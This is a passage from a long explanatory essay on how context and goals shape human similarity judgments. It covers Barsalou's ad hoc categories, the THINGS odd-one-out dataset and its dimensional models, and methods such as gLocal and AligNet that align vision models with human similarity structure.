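A later experiment by Barsalou, which Scott also describes, kept the items constant and changed only the name of the category. Participants read about five habits of each of several imaginary people, including how often they jogged and read a newspaper. Barsalou told some participants that the people were physical education teachers and current events teachers, and others that they were Q programmers and Z programmers. Typicality ratings depended on jogging or newspaper reading for the teachers, but on overall resemblance for the programmers.

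Scott objects that participants already had a concept of a physical education teacher, and that jogging may have been the only listed habit that seemed relevant to it. This is a reasonable explanation of why the name mattered, but it doesn't solve the problem for a model, because nobody could predict the ratings from the descriptions without also knowing what participants thought they were rating.

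### Two things at the same wedding

Barsalou's experiment published in 1982 is the closest to a similarity dataset. People rated how alike two things were, with or without the name of a category that contained both. The example of the snake and the raccoon that seemed more alike as pets comes from this experiment. Naming the category raised ratings for pairs from ad hoc categories but not for pairs from common categories such as fruit.

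Barsalou explained the result by distinguishing two kinds of property. A context-independent property comes to mind whenever a person thinks of the thing, as "round" does for a basketball. A context-dependent property, such as "floats," rarely comes to mind unless the situation calls for it, as when the ball is near water. If members of ad hoc categories share mostly context-dependent properties, people will miss the resemblance until they hear the category's name. Fruits share properties that come to mind anyway, so hearing the word "fruit" doesn't make them seem more similar.

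Anthony's (2004) doctoral thesis, *The Role of Situational Information in Conceptual Knowledge*, tested how far the 1982 result holds. The 130 participants each rated 30 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. Some saw a category name, such as "things people take to a wedding", above each pair, and others did not. Anthony asked 87 of the participants to write down what they were considering, and gave them 90 seconds per pair. The other 43 worked at their own pace and took about 10 minutes in total. The table shows the average ratings for pairs from ad hoc categories.

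| Pair | Quick, no name | Quick, with name | Explained, no name | Explained, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both typical of the category | 2.74 | 4.49 | 3.57 | 3.99 |
| Both atypical | 2.21 | 3.33 | 2.82 | 2.92 |
| One of each | 2.08 | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.89 |

The name raised ratings by about 1.3 points on average among people who answered quickly, which confirms Barsalou's finding. Among people who explained their answers, it raised ratings by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. For pairs from common categories, the name had no reliable effect on quick ratings and slightly lowered the ratings that people explained.

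Anthony's main explanation is that people with time to think supply a context of their own. A camera and confetti, for example, suggest a wedding without a prompt. Some participants' written explanations fit this, such as one that connected a cake and a hat through weddings and summer days. But of the 773 written explanations for ad hoc pairs without a category name, only 10 percent mentioned the category and another 4 percent came close. People may have thought of other situations or not written down what they thought of, but these percentages are low if self-supplied context has to account for most of the change.

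Explaining also gave people who saw the name more time to decide that it didn't matter much. One participant, comparing rice and cake, wrote "So what if they are both at a wedding." With the name shown, the group that explained rated typical pairs lower (3.99) than the quick group did (4.49), so both processes probably affected the ratings.

Anthony also doubts that hidden properties fully explain the effect. It is hard to name a property that confetti and a camera share, except that people take both to weddings. People may simply treat having a role in the same event as a similarity. In a 1999 study that she reviews, Edward Wisniewski and Miriam Bassok found that people rated pairs like milk and cow as more similar than pairs like milk and horse, although milk resembles neither animal. If people do treat shared roles this way, a goal can add a connection between two things as well as draw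 attention to each one's own properties.

### Are stable concepts a fiction?

By 1987 Barsalou had extended the argument from ad hoc categories to all categories. He concluded that people assemble a concept of a bird each time from part of what they know, rather than retrieving a fixed one from memory. He called stable concepts an "analytic fiction". If he was right, averaged similarity ratings would not measure anything that exists in a person's head between judgments.

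Part of his evidence was that people disagree more than the published figures had suggested. Rosch had reported correlations above 0.90, but between the average ratings of two halves of a large group. Across 20 groups that Barsalou examined, the average correlation between two individuals was between 0.30 and 0.60. Both figures can be right. If two people correlate at *r* on average, the averages of two groups of *k* people should correlate at about

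kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* at 0.3 and 100 people in each group, this is 30 / 30.7, or 0.98. High reliability for averaged judgments is therefore weak evidence that any two judges agree, and this also holds for the reliability figures of similarity datasets.

Barsalou also found that people's ratings changed somewhat over time. When they rated the same items again, more than an hour and up to a month later, the correlation with their earlier ratings was about 0.80. Their answers also changed with the point of view. American students chose robins and sparrows as typical birds from an American viewpoint, but swans and peacocks when he asked them to take a Chinese one.

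Scott thinks all of this can be explained without unstable concepts. A self-correlation of 0.80 is fairly high, and most of the changes concerned moderately typical items, where a rating scale leaves people room to vary. The students who took a Chinese viewpoint may have been using a different concept, "bird from a Chinese point of view", while their concept of a bird stayed the same. This is a fair reply as psychology, but someone fitting a model to ratings still has to account for the variation, because the rating of a swan depends on the instructions.

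Barsalou's own distinction also counts against the strongest version of his claim. If "round" comes to mind whenever people think of a basketball, part of the concept is stable. His later theory, from 1999, keeps a small core of this kind and adds whatever the situation requires. Scott concedes that ad hoc concepts may work just as Barsalou thought. The size of an ordinary concept's stable core remains in dispute.

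Scott tested whether people work out what a category like "furniture" means from the other items on a list. If they do, breaking up the list should change their ratings. One group of 32 students rated items from lists in a booklet, while another 31 saw one item at a time on a screen, mixed at random with items from nine other categories. For the four categories that both groups rated, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 or higher. For six others, the screen group's ratings correlated at between 0.81 and 0.97 with those Rosch had published almost 30 years earlier.

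This is good evidence that neighboring items matter little to typicality, but weak evidence about goals, because everyone read much the same instructions and had no purpose beyond following them. Scott's data also illustrate Barsalou's point about averages. In the group at the screen, ratings of monsters correlated at 0.78 between halves of the group but only 0.22 between individuals.

Some disagreement between people is stable. Hampton and Passanisi (2016), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, asked people on more than one occasion which items and which features belonged to their concepts. People's answers were closer to their own answers on other occasions than to anyone else's, and people who answered alike on one occasion tended to answer alike on another. A dataset that averages over people therefore discards real differences along with the noise. Recording who gave each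 answer would preserve these differences, but they may be difficult to predict. In five samples, people who agreed about the items were not especially likely to agree about the features, so the features someone considers important in birds would be a poor guide to which birds they find typical.

### Why a goal is hard to record

A model can at least take a choice set as input. If the options for Austria are Sweden, Hungary and Norway, the model already has an embedding for each, and a rule like the one Yearsley and colleagues proposed can calculate the effect of the options from the similarities among them. But a photograph of a dog doesn't show whether the person judging it is deciding what to save from a burning house, so a model can't calculate the effect of that goal from the photograph alone.

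Barsalou's results suggest that attempts to infer the goal from the items and people's choices or groupings would often fail. The students saw four good examples of each ad hoc category, but without the story they came up with nearly six different ideas of what the examples had in common. A model would face the same problem with a dataset that records the items and the answers but not the goal.

Researchers also can't collect judgments for every goal, because there is no complete list of goals. Barsalou calls the number of ad hoc categories indefinitely large. In his account of how people construct them, any property defines the category of things that have it, and people can combine properties freely. If a goal can require, rule out or ignore each of just 20 yes-or-no properties, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Most would serve no sensible purpose, but the useful ones are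 still too many to ask people about one at a time.

A model could also handle new goals as people do, by combining properties. If it already represents the properties, a new goal requires a new combination of them rather than new ratings. For example, "restaurants to watch a sunset in" includes restaurants with large windows, a western exposure and a clear view. The difficult step is working out which properties a goal makes relevant. Barsalou admitted that he could not say how to predict this, and expected the answer to come from a theory of problem solving. A rule that turns contexts into similarities would have to include a way to identify the relevant properties.

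When the instructions leave out a goal, people still judge similarity with one in mind. Anthony argues that people given no context look for a reason to compare the things, or guess what the experimenter has in mind. Given no category name, people rated her typical ad hoc pairs 2.74 on average when they answered quickly and 3.57 when they explained themselves. Neither average is a better measure of how similar the things are apart from any purpose.

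### What the goal changes

Someone could accept all these results and still say that the dog and the album are just as alike during the fire as before. On this view, the person's knowledge of both stays the same, and the goal determines which parts of it they use. Barsalou's 1983 account is close to this: the same comparison process runs in every case, but the concept of an ad hoc category contains only the properties that matter to the goal, so the others effectively have zero weight.

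An engineer could then keep one embedding and change the weights for each goal, as in the toy model. This works only if the embedding contains the relevant properties, and training on judgments made without a goal can remove them. Suppose people with no goal in mind give the album and the magazine a similarity of 16 and give the other two pairs 0. The points (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 0) fit those judgments perfectly. But the album and the magazine are now the same point, so no choice of weights can recover the fact that only one of them is irreplaceable. In this example, matching the context-free ratings more closely would have made the model worse at deciding what to save.

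The other possibility is that people build part of the representation when they need it. Hardly anyone has stored the fact that a grandfather clock won't fit through the bathroom window. In a fire they could work it out from the sizes of the two, but the answer depends on the clock and that window together, so it isn't a stored feature of the clock that only needs more weight. A model of this process would have to take both the item and the situation as input and compute a new embedding for each combination. The clock would have no single point in the space, although the procedure that placed it could stay the same.

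Predictions about new objects can separate these accounts, which ratings of a fixed set cannot easily do because an embedding with enough dimensions can fit almost any table of ratings. Researchers could collect ratings of household objects under a new goal, use some of them to fit weights for that goal to an unchanged embedding, and then predict the rest. If the predictions were about as accurate as the reliability of the ratings allowed, stored properties and adjustable weights would be enough for that goal. The hardest test would be goals like escaping through a window, where people have to work out the relevant property on the spot.

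## The THINGS judgments and what averaging over contexts produces

When researchers ask people to judge similarity without giving them a goal, people supply their own. The THINGS judgments are 4.7 million answers collected this way, and researchers now train vision models on them. A model fitted to all the answers learns an average over whatever the judges had in mind. A short calculation shows what that average is and how much it depends on the people who collected the data.

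### Three photographs and hardly any instructions

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes the full collection, which covers 1,854 kinds of object that have a name in American English, with one photograph of each. Online workers saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out. The researchers told them to focus on the object but did not explain what makes something the odd one out. Workers took a median of under three seconds per answer and earned ten cents for every 20 answers. The researchers dropped about 15 percent of the answers because they came from workers who had been too fast, too repetitive or inconsistent about their age. The remaining answers came from 12,340 workers.

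The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so even 4.7 million answers cover less than half a percent of them. Because the researchers drew the triplets at random, each pair of objects appeared only about eight times, usually with a different third object. Eight answers are too few to measure a pair's similarity directly, so the researchers needed a model that could estimate it from answers about other objects.

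### From choices to dimensions

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, built such a model from roughly the first 1.46 million answers. Each object gets a list of non-negative numbers, and the softmax rule from the first section turns the inner products between these lists into choice probabilities. The researchers fitted the numbers to make people's choices probable, with a penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers, which pushes most of them almost to zero. They started with 90 dimensions and kept 49, and the median object had 14 numbers above zero.

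The penalty also merges similar dimensions. Suppose a tomato and a lipstick both score 1 on two nearly identical dimensions for redness. These dimensions add 2 to the inner product and 2 to each object's penalty. Replacing them with a single dimension on which both objects score 1.41 still adds about 2 to the inner product, but only 1.41 to each object's penalty.

Many of the remaining dimensions are easy to name. The highest-scoring objects are animals on one dimension, metal objects on another, wooden objects on a third, and red objects on a fourth. Nobody gave the model these properties, so it must have recovered them from the choices.

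To test the model, Zheng and colleagues picked 48 objects from different categories and collected answers for all 17,296 triplets among them. They refitted the model without any earlier triplet that contained two of the 48. They then calculated how often people had grouped each pair of objects when both were in view. The model's predictions correlated with these frequencies at 0.899. Image models can estimate the 49 dimensions from a photograph, which extends the method to photographs that nobody has judged. For varied objects, similarities calculated from those estimates correlated with separately collected judgments at up to 0.898.

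The number of dimensions depends on the amount of data and the method of analysis. With all 4.7 million answers, the same method gave 66, partly because it could now separate green things from plants. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) reanalyzed the same answers with another method and needed only 35. The two models predicted new choices almost equally well, at 64.12 and 63.97 percent. A few dozen dimensions can evidently capture the structure in people's choices, but the choices do not determine the exact number.

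### The third object is a small context

In an odd-one-out task, whether people group two objects depends on the third. Zheng and colleagues intended this, and treated the other objects in a triplet as a stand-in for the many situations in which someone might meet an object. In their example, people might group a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, because both are food, but group the milk with wine when wine replaces the table, because both are drinks.

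Researchers get one similarity value for tomato and milk by averaging over the third objects shown with them. Suppose people group the two together in 90 percent of triplets where the third object is not food, and in 30 percent of those where it is. These percentages are invented, but the averaging works the same way with any others.

| Share of third objects that are food | Average share of people who group tomato and milk |
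|---|---|
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 30% |

All three averages are correct, each for a different list of objects. Hebart and colleagues write that a broad set of objects offers a principled way to measure "context-independent perceived similarity". An average over many contexts depends less on any one of them, but it still depends on which contexts were included and how often. In THINGS every object is about equally likely to be the third one, so an aardvark turns up as often as a table. That is a reasonable choice for a psychologist who wants to cover the whole vocabulary, but it doesn't reflect how often people encounter each object.

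Most random triplets mix objects from different categories, so the answers contain much more information about how animals differ from furniture than about how one chair differs from another. Hebart and colleagues accounted for this when they used the model to predict similarity ratings within categories. For ratings of animals, for example, they averaged only over triplets in which the third object was also an animal. The image models that reached 0.898 on varied objects scored at most 0.541 on sets from a single category, such as fruit or furniture. These models may have learned too little about the details that matter within a category. Either way, a similarity value that works well for a mixed list of objects can work badly for a narrow one.

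None of this proves that the third object changes how similar the other two seem. A model with fixed inner products can reproduce the milk example if milk and wine have a higher inner product than tomato and milk. In Tversky's experiment with Austria, Sweden and Hungary, fixed similarities failed because the ratio of choices between the same two answers changed with the other options. Triplets do not allow that test, because the pairs tomato and milk and tomato and wine are both possible answers only in the triplet that contains all three objects.

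People's judgments could still be circular, as they were with the wedges, and then no fixed similarities would fit them all. For example, most people might group the tomato with the lipstick rather than a rock, with the rock rather than a balloon, and with the balloon rather than the lipstick. Finding such circles would take many answers to each of the three triplets, but the main dataset has only one answer for nearly every triplet it includes. Good predictions from fixed inner products are therefore weak evidence that similarity does not depend on the choice set.

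### What a model learns from pooled answers

The dataset records the third object but not the respect in which each worker compared the three. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who see a tomato, a lipstick and a rock might group the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can serve as projectiles.

Suppose judges think mainly of color half the time and of what one could throw the other half. They group the tomato with the lipstick 80 percent of the time when thinking of color and 20 percent of the time when thinking of throwing. Otherwise, they group it with the rock. A model with no information about what a judge is thinking of has to give a single probability, *q*, that the judge will choose the lipstick.

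The usual training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. If a share *p* of all answers is "lipstick", the average loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero when *q* equals *p*. The best single prediction is therefore the overall share of people who choose the lipstick:

p = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

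With *q* at 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A model given the context would predict 0.8 in one context and 0.2 in the other, for a loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500 nats in both. The gap of 0.193 nats is the mutual information between context and answer, which measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. More data or a bigger network won't close the gap unless the model can distinguish the contexts.

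The 50 percent prediction is accurate for the pooled judgments, but people don't split evenly in either context. The percentage also changes if one context is more common than the other.

| How often judges think of color | Best single prediction | Loss without the context | Loss with the context | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.573 | 0.500 | 0.073 |

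In the second row, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 gives 74 percent, so the gap from the more common context's 80 percent shrinks to 6 points. But for judges who are thinking of throwing, the model's loss is now 1.14 nats, far worse than the 0.693 it would get by always answering 50 percent. An engineer who looked only at the average loss would hardly notice, because these judges supply just a tenth of the data.

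The same problem arises when researchers train language models on people's preferences between answers. The standard method gives each answer one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when the data omit something that affected the preferences, this method combines the hidden contexts by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it would beat the others. An option's rank can therefore depend on which other options it is compared with, much as the similarity of tomato and milk depends on the list of third objects.

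An average similarity is thus well defined only once someone has specified which contexts count and how much. Whoever collects the data does this, whether or not they intend to. The THINGS researchers chose the list of nouns and drew the third objects from it evenly. They had less control over the respects, which depended on who signed up, what the photographs showed and how people understood "odd one out". Workers could also do as many sets of 20 as they liked, so the average gives more weight to whatever the busiest workers had in mind.

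### The case for a default context

Someone who finds the average useful can reply that the distribution of contexts is less arbitrary than this suggests. People who get no instructions seem to use much the same respects, which one could call a default context. If they each picked a respect at random from any that Goodman allowed, their answers would hardly agree, and a model could not predict them. The correlation of 0.899 is strong evidence against such random choice, since the model's training data included no comparisons of the 48 objects with one another.

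The dimensions are also fairly stable. When Zheng and colleagues fitted their model 11 more times from different random starting points, it kept between 47 and 50 dimensions, and about 39 of them, on average, closely matched between any two runs. The embedding also predicted how typical an object is of its category, which the workers had not judged. The median correlation across nine categories was 0.55, although correlations ranged from 0.69 for weapons to −0.14 for animals.

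Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, suggest that people's judgments are fairly consistent partly because people share a tendency to favor some features over others, such as shape over color. In their analysis of the 2018 ratings, a model with only six dimensions explained about 60 percent of the variance for animals. But models fitted to one category did badly when tested on all six groups of photographs. So people probably don't compare animals in quite the same respects by default as they compare furniture.

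According to *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* (2020), the THINGS researchers propose instead that people who consider two objects mentally sample the situations in which they might find or use them. If so, the default context is already an average over situations before researchers pool the answers, and it depends on which situations come to mind.

People's default similarity judgments leave out some properties. In *Assessing psychological, neural and AI-based representational geometries across multiple similarity properties*, researchers collected ratings of 280 objects on eight kinds of similarity. Ratings of general similarity grouped with ratings of several object features, while color and feelings about the objects, such as how scary they are, each formed a separate group. A model aligned with general similarity could therefore be poor at predicting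 which animals people find similarly scary.

The default also depends on the task. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight similarity tasks, each with 100 online participants. For photographs of natural objects, reaction-time tasks mainly reflected visual features, sorting tasks mainly reflected meaning, and choice tasks such as the odd-one-out task reflected both. The tasks differed less for abstract shapes. This fits the idea that people can compare everyday objects in several respects and that the task helps select among them.

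A default context is therefore a real regularity in how people behave, and a sensible target for a model that has to guess what an uninstructed person would say. It is a poor target for someone interested in similarity in a particular respect, because the default may give that respect little weight.

### What the noise ceiling hides

Since people disagree, no model can predict every answer. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, by showing the same triplet to many people. Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues (2022) explain the calculation in the supplement to *VICE*. If people's choices among the three objects in a triplet split 20, 30 and 50 percent, a model does best by always predicting the most popular choice, which is right half the time. If the split is 10, 80 and 10 percent, it can be right 80 percent of the time. The noise ceiling is the average of these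 best scores over all the repeated triplets.

For THINGS the ceiling is about 68 percent, and guessing would score 33. Some triplets are harder than others. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a cat, a dog and a candelabra, where the answer is obvious, with a knife, a table and a candelabra, where it isn't. The model with 66 dimensions scored 64 percent, about nine tenths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. This might suggest that the model captures nearly everything about these judgments.

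That conclusion assumes that all disagreement between people is noise. In the tomato example, the ceiling is 50 percent when the contexts are equally common, and a model without the context reaches it. That model is perfect by this measure, but a model given the context would be right 80 percent of the time. Several quite different populations would produce the same ceiling.

| Population | Share choosing the lipstick | Same person gives the same answer twice |
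|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Each person switches at random between color and throwing, and always follows the respect of the moment | 50% | 50% |
| Half the people always go by color and the other half by throwing | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice helps show how much of the disagreement between people is random. Hebart, Contier and colleagues did this with 1,000 triplets and estimated a ceiling of about 86 percent within a person, compared with 68 percent between people. They treat 86 percent as an upper bound because each triplet was repeated after only 16 to 20 others, so people may have remembered their first answers. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a good part of the disagreement is not random. They conclude that models of individual participants might capture much more of the variation.

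Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their model does not distinguish variation within a person from variation between people. The *VICE* supplement points out that pooling would be justified if everyone shared the same mental representations. But two people could share those representations and still disagree about the tomato, because one is thinking about color and the other about throwing. They could also both compare colors and still disagree about whether a particular tomato is closer in color to the lipstick or to the rock. The ceiling is the same in both cases, but only the first disagreement would go away if the researchers specified the respect in which to compare the objects.

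People can change their similarity judgments when told which criterion to use. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, gave 695 students the triplet task with 190 of the THINGS objects. Some students chose the two objects that looked most alike, others the two that were most alike in concept, such as what people use them for, and others the two they would most likely find together. In each group, some students saw photographs and others saw only words. The similarity tables from photographs and words were close when the criterion was the same, while tables for different criteria were less similar.

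The students received some coaching on which kind of similarity to judge. The instructions for the third task used a parrot, a chick and a tractor as an example. They gave the chick and the tractor as the correct answer, because both could be on a farm, and warned against choosing the two birds. The experiment therefore shows that one set of objects can produce several orderly similarity tables, but not how often workers without such instructions differed in the kind of similarity they judged.

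To find out, researchers could show the 1,000 triplets that many people have already judged to new groups, and tell each group which respect to compare the objects in. If agreement rose well above 68 percent, differences in respect would be a likely cause of the original disagreement, although a named respect might also be easier to judge. Researchers could also check whether a mixture of the new groups' answers reproduces the old ones. If 80 percent choose the lipstick when asked about color and 20 percent when asked about throwing, we would expect people evenly divided between the two to choose it 50 percent of the time without instructions. A share of 95 percent would mean that they had been comparing the objects in some other way.

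## Training vision models on one human similarity structure

Several research teams have trained vision models on the THINGS judgments, treating them as a single set of similarities, and many of the models then classified images better. This is probably the best practical argument for a context-free target, because training on a badly defined target should not keep improving models. Much of the evidence comes from three studies led by Lukas Muttenthaler, published in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The first two are now mainly of historical interest, but they explain the design of the third.

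### Bigger models were not more human-like

In the 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how often vision models picked the same odd one out as people. A model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was almost unrelated to its agreement with people (r = 0.099). Agreement did not rise with the number of parameters either. It varied much more with a network's training objective than with its architecture.

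Agreement with people also depended on the training data. After the researchers fitted a linear transformation to each model's embeddings, the models trained on captioned images or on a labelled collection much larger than ImageNet agreed best. These models all scored between 60 and 61.5 percent, below the noise ceiling of about 67 percent, even though the captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The researchers therefore suspected that more data of the same kind would not close the gap.

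A linear transformation makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of the old ones. The transformation fitted to THINGS also improved agreement with two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen, so what it captured extends beyond the odd-one-out task. Models represented food and animals well, but the transformation was less able to recover objects related to sports or royalty.

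### Why the first transformation did harm

The next question was whether a model that agrees more with people is also more useful. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, began with a method they called naive. The alignment loss is the usual one, averaged over *n* judgments, where *p* is the probability that the transformed model gives to the pair the person grouped together:

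L_global = −(1/n) Σ ln p

The naive method looks for the matrix of weights W that minimizes

L_global + λ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ determines how much this penalty counts.

The penalty limits overfitting, but it also removes information that isn't needed to predict the judgments. The THINGS judgments contain little information about how one cat differs from another. Suppose one dimension of an embedding measures how animal-like a thing is and a second separates tabbies from Siamese cats. A tabby is at (4, 1) and a Siamese at (4, −1). W multiplies the first dimension by w₁ and the second by w₂, so the penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂². If fitting the judgments requires w₁ to be 2 but does not depend on w₂, the penalty is smallest when w₂ is 0. Both cats then move to (8, 0), so the transformed embedding no longer distinguishes them.

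In the real experiment, only 12.2 percent of ImageNet images kept their nearest neighbor after the naive transformation. The researchers therefore changed the penalty to ‖W − mI‖², where I is the matrix that leaves every embedding unchanged and m is the average of W's diagonal weights. In the example, this penalty is (w₁ − m)² + (w₂ − m)². If w₁ is 2, the penalty is zero when w₂ is also 2, so the cats move to (8, 2) and (8, −2) and stay distinct.

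The final method, gLocal (short for global-local), adds a term that protects nearest neighbors directly:

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − mI‖²

A softmax turns each image's similarities to all the other images into probabilities, before and after the transformation, and L_local is the cross-entropy between the two sets. Since the closest images get most of the probability, the loss rises when an image's neighbors change. The weight α sets the balance between agreeing with people and preserving neighbors. With gLocal, 76.3 percent of images kept their nearest neighbor. With the new penalty but without L_local, 73.7 percent did, so most of the improvement came from the penalty.

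The table shows the results for one version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In the few-shot tests, a simple classifier learned each category from five examples. In the anomaly detection tests, the model picked out images that did not belong to a category. The anomaly detection scores are the chance, in percent, that the model rates a random image from outside the category as more anomalous than a random image from inside it.

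| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Few-shot accuracy, average | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection, average | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The naive and gLocal versions match human judgments on THINGS equally well, but their few-shot accuracy differs by 22 points, so agreement on THINGS alone is a poor guide to usefulness. The harm also depended on the task. In all three CLIP models for which the researchers report averages, the naive transformation lowered few-shot accuracy by 12 to 20 points, but it improved anomaly detection in two of them.

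The gains from gLocal were largest when the categories were broad. On one test, the model saw five examples of a broad category and then had to recognize kinds of thing not among them. Accuracy rose from 65.3 to 71.9 percent. In a similar test of anomaly detection, the score rose from 73.7 to 87.1.

As a control, the researchers fitted gLocal to false judgments, in which the odd one out was always an object the person had not chosen. This either left the model unchanged or made it considerably worse, so the gains depended on what people had chosen and not just on the fitting procedure.

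Models trained only on ImageNet gained little from gLocal. The researchers suggest that these models may never have learned the concepts people use to organize objects. gLocal is a linear transformation, which can only recombine information already in the embedding, so helping these models would require changing the networks themselves.

### AligNet: ten million judgments from a model

Changing all of a network's weights takes more data than changing one matrix, and human judgments are expensive. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) therefore had one model imitate human judgments, then used that model's judgments to train other models. They called the method AligNet.

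The teacher, the model that imitated people, was a version of SigLIP, another model trained to match images with captions. The researchers fitted a linear transformation to its 1,152-number embeddings, with a penalty like the one that kept the two cats apart. They used probabilities from VICE, a Bayesian model of the THINGS judgments, instead of single choices. For a triplet, VICE might estimate that 50 percent of people would group the first pair, 30 percent the second and 20 percent the third. The teacher thus learned how divided people would be, although the probabilities don't show whether people were divided because they judged similarity in different respects or for some other reason. The teacher's agreement with individual choices on THINGS rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent.

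Next, they ran the ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sorted the embeddings into 500 clusters. They made ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher gave to each of the three possible pairs. Each label is the teacher's estimate of what people would say, based on human judgments of 1,854 other photographs.

They then trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a triplet shows a lizard, a dog and a leaf. The teacher gives 0.7 to lizard and dog, 0.2 to lizard and leaf, and 0.1 to dog and leaf, while the student gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The loss for the triplet is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums each teacher probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the student's:

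0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.63

If training moves the student to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss drops to 0.03. Another penalty kept the student's weights close to their starting values to preserve what it had learned in earlier training.

The lizard example is close to a real case. One ImageNet classifier originally placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colors or backgrounds. After training, lizards were closer to other animals. Images from the same broad category tended to move closer together, and images from different ones tended to move farther apart.

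### Three levels of comparison

To see whether the students had learned more than broad distinctions, the researchers collected a new dataset called Levels. They asked 473 people to pick the odd one out in triplets of images. Broad triplets had images from three different categories, fine triplets had images from a single category, and boundary triplets had two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model was correct if it matched the majority.

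The table's percentages, from before and after training, come from the supplement to the preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024). ViT-B is an ImageNet classifier, CapPa learned to write captions, and the two DINO models learned from images alone. The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four.

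| Model | Broad | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| CapPa | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| One person | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

ViT-B's accuracy on broad triplets rose from barely above chance (33 percent) to 68 percent. Its accuracy on fine triplets rose less, but that gain is more surprising because THINGS contains almost no comparisons of this kind. The researchers think the broad structure from people combined well with the detail the teacher already had.

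On two of the three levels, the students scored higher than one person did. A model can do this without understanding human similarity better than people do, because it can always make the most popular choice, while a person sometimes makes a less popular one. Suppose 70 percent of people would choose the same image in a triplet and the rest would choose one other image. A model that always chooses the popular image will match the majority of five people about 84 percent of the time. Someone from the same population will match the majority of four others only about 61 percent of the time, with ties split evenly.

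Training also made the student models' uncertainty a better predictor of how long people took to answer. On broad triplets, the correlation between the two was near zero for most models before training and moderate afterward. A model fitted to averaged judgments can therefore learn which comparisons are hard for people, even without information about why they are hard.

### How much of the improvement came from people

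AligNet also improved results on ordinary computer vision tasks. The researchers tested four student models on ten datasets, giving a simple classifier only one example per category. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. All the student models also improved on tests where a broad category, such as dogs, contained different breeds or types in training than in testing. On ImageNet photographs that most classifiers mislabel, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

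When Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 existing models, the link between alignment and robustness remained after they corrected for ImageNet accuracy. The AligNet results are better evidence that alignment training helps, because they come from comparing the same model before and after training.

These results do not yet show that the human judgments caused the improvement, because the students also learned from a strong teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this with UnaligNet, a version trained the same way but without fitting the teacher to human judgments. It produced most of the improvement in learning from one example. Adding the human judgments made a further small but statistically significant difference, with better results in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. Comparing only the results before and after the full procedure could therefore easily overstate the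 effect of the human judgments.

Students trained on random triplets did consistently and substantially worse than those trained on triplets from the 500 clusters. But triplets based on ImageNet's own category labels worked just as well as triplets from the clusters.

The human judgments probably mattered more for broad categories. Some students outperformed the teacher on one test with changing kinds, which the researchers take as a hint that the human part of the data was responsible. They also trained a network from scratch on the AligNet labels alone, and it nearly matched the other students on several broad-category tests. But its accuracy on ImageNet from one example per category was about 27 percent, compared with 56 percent for a SigLIP model of the same size. The labels evidently contain a lot of information about broad categories and much less about the finer distinctions ImageNet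 requires.

### Where the training failed or did harm

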